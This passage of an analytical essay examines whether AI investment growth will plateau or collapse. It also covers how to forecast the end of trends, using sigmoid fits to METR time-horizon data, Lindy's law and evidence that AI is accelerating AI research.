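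Customer spending on AI is better evidence. Jassy said in October that Amazon's cloud business could grow more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. According to Epoch's November figures, OpenAI's spending on compute is growing 3x a year and Anthropic's 4x, which also means rapidly growing income for the companies that own data centers. Part of that money comes from the developers' investors, though, and could stop if investors lost confidence. The most direct answer to Storm is that Anthropic's revenue multiplied in early 2026, which suggests that customers will pay for AI on a much larger scale than in 2025. Meta, however, says that its AI system Muse still takes a great deal of compute to run, and expects profits only once revenue has grown and running costs have fallen more than tenfold.

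Stein's law applies to the optimists' evidence too. Nvidia's sales, at about $460 billion a year, equal 1.4% of US GDP. If they kept doubling every year, they would equal all of US GDP in less than seven years. Anthropic could not keep up its early 2026 growth for long either, since revenue that triples every year grows 243-fold in five years. Investors need such growth to last only long enough to cover what the companies have already spent. Whether it lasts that long depends on how fast spending keeps rising, because each year's increase raises the revenue the industry needs.

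### Earlier forecasts of a slowdown

In 2025, analysts expected growth in capital expenditure to fall to about 16–26% in 2026. At those rates, the four companies would have spent $476–517 billion over the year. They had spent more than $515 billion by the end of September 2026, and their plans for the full year imply growth of 76–80%, roughly three to five times what the analysts expected.

The companies underestimated their own spending too. In January their combined plans came to a little over $640 billion, including an estimate for Microsoft, and by October they had added at least $80 billion. In a 2025 report that Storm cites, JP Morgan forecast that data centers would need more than $1.4 trillion a year by 2030, more than financial markets could then supply. Spending may reach that level three years early. Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* reports a forecast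 by the research firm TrendForce that nine American and Chinese companies will spend over $1.5 trillion in 2027, 60% more than in 2026. TrendForce had previously forecast a 50% increase.

Analysts still expect a slowdown, but later than before. Slok reports a consensus that large technology companies' capital expenditure will stay at roughly 3% of GDP from 2027 to 2029, which means its growth would fall almost at once from about 80% to the pace of the economy. Growth has to slow eventually, and one bad miss doesn't make this forecast wrong, but analysts have already predicted a slowdown a year too early.

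### Leveling off or collapse

Whether AI spending levels off or collapses matters a great deal, because the stock of equipment keeps growing when spending levels off. Suppose a company has raised its spending on servers by 80% every year and each server lasts six years. The servers in use will have cost about 2.2 times its latest annual spending. If it then holds spending constant, that figure rises to 6 over the next five years, so the stock nearly triples in value with no further growth in spending, and better chips add to its computing power.

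Suppliers and investors would feel a plateau much sooner. Nvidia's revenue would stop growing when its customers' spending did, and Storm notes that investors were paying more than 50 times the company's annual earnings for its shares in 2025 because they expected soaring profits. A plateau could therefore bring down share prices and make lenders more cautious, and spending might then fall. Slok notes that the collapse in telecom investment after its 2000 peak tipped the United States into a recession, though it was the mildest since the Second World War.

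Data center financing adds to this risk. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that debt often covers 70–80% of the cost of the buildings and their power supply. An owner who has borrowed 75% loses the entire investment if the property's value falls by a quarter. Much of this debt is also outside the large technology companies' accounts, in joint ventures and other separate entities, where outsiders have trouble tracking it.

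Josh Bivens of the Economic Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, thinks the financing is less fragile than it was in the housing bubble. He estimates that a $10 trillion fall in share values would reduce consumer spending by about 0.65% of GDP. If the four companies also halved their US investment, this would directly remove another 0.8% of GDP, though part of the loss would fall on foreign chip factories.

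Krugman hopes an early slowdown would prevent a collapse. If lenders and local opponents hold companies back now, the companies will spend less on data centers that never earn back their cost, and the bubble may deflate instead of bursting. A slowdown could also prolong the boom, since demand would have time to catch up and existing data centers would face less new competition. But this works only if lenders become cautious gradually. If they all refuse to refinance at once, companies that depend on borrowing could fail, and Krugman thinks CoreWeave may well be one of them.

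As of late 2026, credit markets show signs of trouble at the weaker companies, but the strongest companies plan to spend more. Microsoft cut its 2026 spending plan by $5 billion in October, but only because suppliers were late in delivering capacity. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027, and Google expects a significant increase. Google has also committed to $924 billion of future purchases, more than four times its 2026 capital expenditure, though the total includes energy and other items. Such contracts make a sudden stop in spending less likely but more expensive. Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will probably spend a trillion dollars in 2027, about 37% more than in 2026. That growth rate would be roughly half the current one.

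## Whether anyone can tell when a trend will stop

The analysts who expected AI spending to slow in 2026 were right that it had to slow eventually, but that didn't help them predict when. The American blogger Scott Alexander made the same point about forecasts of AI's abilities in May 2026. His Astral Codex Ten essay *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* responds to the slogan that "all exponentials eventually become sigmoids," which people use against anyone who extrapolates AI progress to an alarming level. A sigmoid is an S-shaped curve that begins like an exponential and flattens towards a ceiling. The slogan is a version of Stein's law, though Alexander never mentions Stein. He agrees that every process runs into physical or practical limits, but objects that this doesn't show when progress will slow.

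### Ends called too early

Alexander gives three examples of forecasters who predicted too early that a trend would flatten. In one, the United Nations kept projecting that falling birthrates would decline more slowly, but they kept falling at the same pace. In another, the *World Energy Outlook*, the International Energy Agency's yearly report, kept forecasting that new solar installations would level off, but they kept growing. Alexander chose these cases because the forecasts failed, so they don't show how often such forecasts fail. He also admits that birthrates must flatten eventually, and that South Korea's may have done so in 2025.

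He gives first place to *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026), a paper from the Wharton School of the University of Pennsylvania. Ge and colleagues fitted a sigmoid to METR's time horizons, which measure how long a task AI systems can complete, for 15 leading models from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The curve's turning point, where growth begins to slow, fell on June 6, 2025, eight months before they published.

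A sigmoid reaches half its ceiling at its turning point. GPT-5, released two months after the supposed turning point, had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The fitted ceiling therefore cannot have been much above four and a half hours. Claude Opus 4.5 had reached about five hours in December 2025, before the paper appeared. Eleven days after the paper's date, METR added Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the 95% interval for that estimate runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, so even its lower end is above the ceiling.

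The sigmoid had fitted the earlier data far better than METR's exponential, with a mean squared error of 27 against 340. But Ge and colleagues fitted their curve by minimizing errors in the time horizon itself, while METR minimized errors in the horizon's logarithm. Without the logarithm, a 10% error on a two-hour horizon counts as much as a 100% error on a 12-minute one, so the newest few models largely determine the curve. Ge and colleagues acknowledged that the comparison was unfair.

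They made a second forecast, which should be tested separately. It treats a model's ability as the product of two sigmoids, one for the base model and one for reasoning, the step-by-step working that developers began training models to do in 2024. It puts the inflection point for base ability in November 2024 and the one for reasoning on June 6, 2026. The forecast stayed close to METR's exponential until about July 3, 2026, and then fell below it.

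METR published new measurements on November 20. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models now complete tasks that take people about a work week, and that this length keeps doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The long-run trend had implied a little under 20 hours by the end of 2026. A work week is about twice that, so progress has been faster than even the exponential trend that Ge and colleagues thought would prove too high. In January, Cotra, who works at METR, had guessed 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40.

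Ge and colleagues said they wanted to show how fragile the exponential forecasts were. They also said that continued exponential growth was plausible. They asked others to check later which forecasts had done better, and theirs has done badly on that test.

### How good the yardstick is

In METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also report that measuring these capabilities is becoming more difficult. Earlier in the year, METR had warned that its estimates above 16 hours were unreliable because it had too few long tasks. The update adds longer tasks, which makes comparison with the old figures less exact.

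METR's estimate of the doubling time seems more reliable than its estimates of individual time horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty about how long people take to do each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

A steady doubling time need not mean steady progress. Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI systems. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 therefore takes much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The trend on the chart could bend or stay straight because of the tasks used to measure it.

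Most of METR's tasks have answers that a computer can check. The models did worse on work that calls for judgment. When METR asked them to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's chart with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated time horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's own figure and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied. Progress on real work could therefore be slowing while the benchmark trend continues.

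### Why early data cannot fix the ceiling

Better measurements would not have saved the Wharton forecast, because sigmoids with very different ceilings look almost the same before they turn. Suppose that a quantity starts at 1 and at first almost doubles every year, but has a ceiling *C*. A sigmoid with these properties is

x(t) = C / (1 + (C − 1) × 2^(−t))

where *t* is the number of years since the start. The table compares a ceiling of 1,000 with one a hundred times higher, and with no ceiling at all.

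| Year | Ceiling of 1,000 | Ceiling of 100,000 | No ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7.9 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| 5 | 31.0 | 32.0 | 32.0 |
| 7 | 114 | 128 | 128 |
| 10 | 506 | 1,014 | 1,024 |
| 15 | 970 | 24,681 | 32,768 |

After five years and thirtyfold growth, the first two columns differ by 3%. In year 10, the lower curve is at its turning point and the gap is a factor of two, which is less than the possible systematic error in METR's horizons. By year 15, the upper curve is 25 times as high as the lower one.

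One reason METR gives for not fitting sigmoids to its data is that small differences in the data produce wildly different ceilings when only the left side of the curve is available. Ge and colleagues report that METR tried a sigmoid in its original paper and found a turning point far in the future. That result has the same problem, because if early data cannot show that a ceiling is near, they cannot show that it is distant either.

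Castro, Ares and colleagues found the same difficulty in epidemics (*Predictability*, PNAS, 2020). They modeled how a lockdown moves people out of reach of infection, and fitted the model to Spain's COVID-19 cases up to March 29, 2020. The model matched the past well, but the fitted parameters allowed opposite futures. The lockdown brought the epidemic to a peak in 26% of projections and only slowed its growth in the other 74%.

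Spain reached its peak around April 18. The government had tightened the lockdown on March 30, which Castro and colleagues think may have helped a good deal. The 26% applied to the measures in force before that change, so it was hardly a failed forecast. When the team repeated the exercise with error-free simulated data, the range of possible futures was still very wide.

In both futures, the number of infections fell below its initial exponential trend. Such a slowdown can lead to a peak or to slower exponential growth, and the two look alike for some time. Training compute shifted to slower exponential growth around 2018.

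### Estimating from age alone

Alexander proposes using Lindy's law when nobody understands what drives a trend. This rule of thumb holds that something of unknown lifespan will last about as long again as it already has. He gives the example of two geysers, one that last erupted 10 minutes ago and another that last erupted 100,000 years ago. Someone who knows nothing else about geysers should expect the first to erupt much sooner.

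The exact version needs one assumption. Call the trend's age *T* and its total lifespan *L*, and suppose that the present is equally likely to fall anywhere in that lifespan. The fraction already past, *T*/*L*, is then equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The trend ends within another *t* years if *L* is less than *T* + *t*, which means that *T*/*L* is greater than *T*/(*T* + *t*). The chance of this is

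P = 1 − T/(T + t) = t/(T + t)

Alexander dates the present era of AI from 2019, which makes it seven years old. The chance that it ends within two more years is 2/9, or 22%.

The median remaining life is seven years, since *t* = 7 gives a chance of one half. The mean is infinite, because each tenfold increase in duration is only about ten times less likely, so longer durations keep adding to the average without limit. For example, there is a 1% chance that the trend lasts at least about 700 more years and a 0.1% chance that it lasts at least about 7,000. Nobody believes that the AI boom's expected remaining duration is infinite, which suggests that the formula should not be taken too literally.

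The answer also depends on when the trend began. If it began with the release of ChatGPT, about 3.5 years before Alexander wrote, the chance that it ends within two years is 36%. If it began in 2012, when OpenAI's analysis of training compute starts, the chance is 12.5%. Alexander's rule is to count from the last time the trend changed shape. If progress at Anthropic changed pace in October 2025, as METR now believes, that trend was about a year old in late 2026, and the chance of another change within two years is 67%.

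The choice of date reflects a doubt about whether trends have lifespans at all. Anyone can time a geyser's eruption, but how long a trend has lasted depends on how it is described. Training compute has grown exponentially since 2012, but its growth slowed in 2018, so one could say either that a single trend has lasted 14 years or that a second one has lasted eight.

The present is also not a random moment in a trend's life. People tend to ask when growth will end once it has become conspicuous and expensive, which probably happens late. Dornbusch's remark that crises are slow to arrive and then happen quickly also suggests this.

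A more serious objection to using Lindy's law is that some trends have known limits. The law gives even odds that a seven-year-old trend will last seven more years, but if the four largest spenders' capital expenditure kept growing at its 2026 pace, it would equal US GDP by then. The law is meant for cases where we know only a trend's age, so it should not be used when we also know of a limit like this. The time horizon has no such obvious ceiling, but the compute and money that raise it do.

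The formula is still a useful check on confidence. Someone who is sure that a seven-year-old trend will end within two years needs a better reason than that it must end sometime. The formula also offers little support to people who extrapolate the trend, because it gives only even odds of the trend reaching 2033.

### Forecasting from causes

Alexander prefers a model of what produces the trend and uses Lindy's law only as a fallback. He asks people who predict a plateau either to supply such a model or to explain why they reject the Lindy estimate. An epidemic, he says, is predictable from how fast the infection spreads, how likely people are to recover and how many are still susceptible. This is too optimistic, because Castro and colleagues used a model with those same factors, and small errors in the rates were enough to make it unclear whether a peak was coming.

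AI forecasters know less about their subject than epidemiologists do about theirs. They can estimate the cost of a data center, but not how long researchers will keep finding new ways to generate training data. CSET's 2022 forecast was based on sensible accounts of cost and chip supply, but growth continued well beyond it.

Causal forecasts can also change a lot because of a single piece of evidence. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts when AI will be good enough that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Until November 2026, the author who expected this soonest gave it a 50% chance of happening before 2029. After METR's assessment of Anthropic, all the authors expected it in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down.

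Such a shift is uncomfortable, but being able to make it is the main advantage of a causal model. A forecaster with such a model can say which finding would change the date, and revise the forecast when that finding arrives. The Lindy estimate would be the same whether chip production had doubled or stopped.

### Trends that end by speeding up

A trend can also break upwards. Alexander's example of successive technologies is the airspeed record, which propellers, turbojets and then ramjets raised in turn. Each improved until it neared its limits and a better one replaced it. Ramjets reached about 3,500 km/h, which is still the record because nobody had enough reason to pay for a successor. An engineer in the propeller age who correctly calculated the top speed of propeller aircraft, and took it as the limit for all aircraft, would have badly underestimated later speeds.

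In the Wharton paper, Ge and colleagues prove a mathematical version of this. If progress is the product of several sigmoids, one for each technology, with evenly spaced turning points, it grows exponentially until the first one turns. The growth rate then falls as each technology flattens, and progress levels off after the last. But the theorem takes the number of technologies as given, and people disagree about that number. Ge and colleagues say that continued AI progress depends on another breakthrough as large as reasoning, and that their data cannot show whether one will arrive.

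Holden Karnofsky's *This Can't Go On* (2021) applied the argument to the world economy. The title is close to Stein's wording, but he doesn't name Stein either. An economy that grows 2% a year doubles about every 35 years, and in 8,200 years it would be 3×10⁷⁰ times its present size. Our galaxy probably has fewer than 10⁷⁰ atoms, so each atom would have to support several economies as large as today's.

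Karnofsky considers three ways for this growth to end: stagnation, collapse and explosion. He doesn't think stagnation is the most likely, because growth has accelerated over thousands of years. If AI or some other technology could do the work of human minds, the fastest growth in history might come just before the economy reaches its limits. An economy that doubled every year would reach them within about 250 years, and one that doubled every month would reach them within 20.

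METR's assessment of Anthropic is the best evidence so far that AI research has begun to speed itself up. METR's staff had access to internal data for eleven weeks and interviewed about 15 employees. The published evidence that the pace of progress has doubled is mainly an index of many benchmarks, on which progress has been 1.9 times as fast as before. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that this figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

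Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could still argue that the pace had not changed, apart from a single jump with Claude Mythos. If METR is right, the trend broke in late 2025 and the public data still left room for doubt a year later.

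*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates how much help researchers must be getting. Progress comes from training compute and better algorithms, so if compute grows no faster than before, algorithms must improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Researchers also need compute for experiments. If compute and labor matter equally, labor must become four to nine times as productive, which is the square of the algorithmic speedup. Each discovery also makes the next one harder, which raises Cotra's estimate to about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve times.

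Cotra's naive extrapolation of this feedback leads to superintelligence within a year. But the same reasoning implies that AI has to help more and more just to keep progress at its new pace, because ideas get harder to find. If AI's contribution stopped growing, progress would slow again, so Stein's law applies to the acceleration as well.

### The level reached before the stop

How far a trend goes can matter more than whether it stops. Every epidemic ends, but in Castro and colleagues' model a strict enough lockdown ends it after a limited share of the population has caught the disease, while under a weaker lockdown it ends when too few people are left to infect.

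The level an AI trend reaches depends heavily on when it stops. A time horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows tenfold in a year. If it is now 40 hours and the trend stops in November 2027, it will level off at about 400 hours, or ten work weeks. If the trend stops a year later, it will level off at about 4,000 hours, or two years of full-time work. A critic who said today that the trend had less than two years left could be right, and AI systems could still take on tasks almost a hundred times as long as they do now.

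What happens after growth in compute slows could also depend on how capable AI is by then. If AI systems can already do most AI research, they could find better algorithms fast enough to make up for some of the lost growth. If they can't, human researchers would have to find those improvements with less new compute for experiments. Naam's figures are a reason to expect AI to reach that threshold later than the benchmarks suggest. A 33-fold gap between benchmark tasks and real work amounts to about five doublings, or 18 months at the current pace, and longer if AI is improving more slowly at real work.
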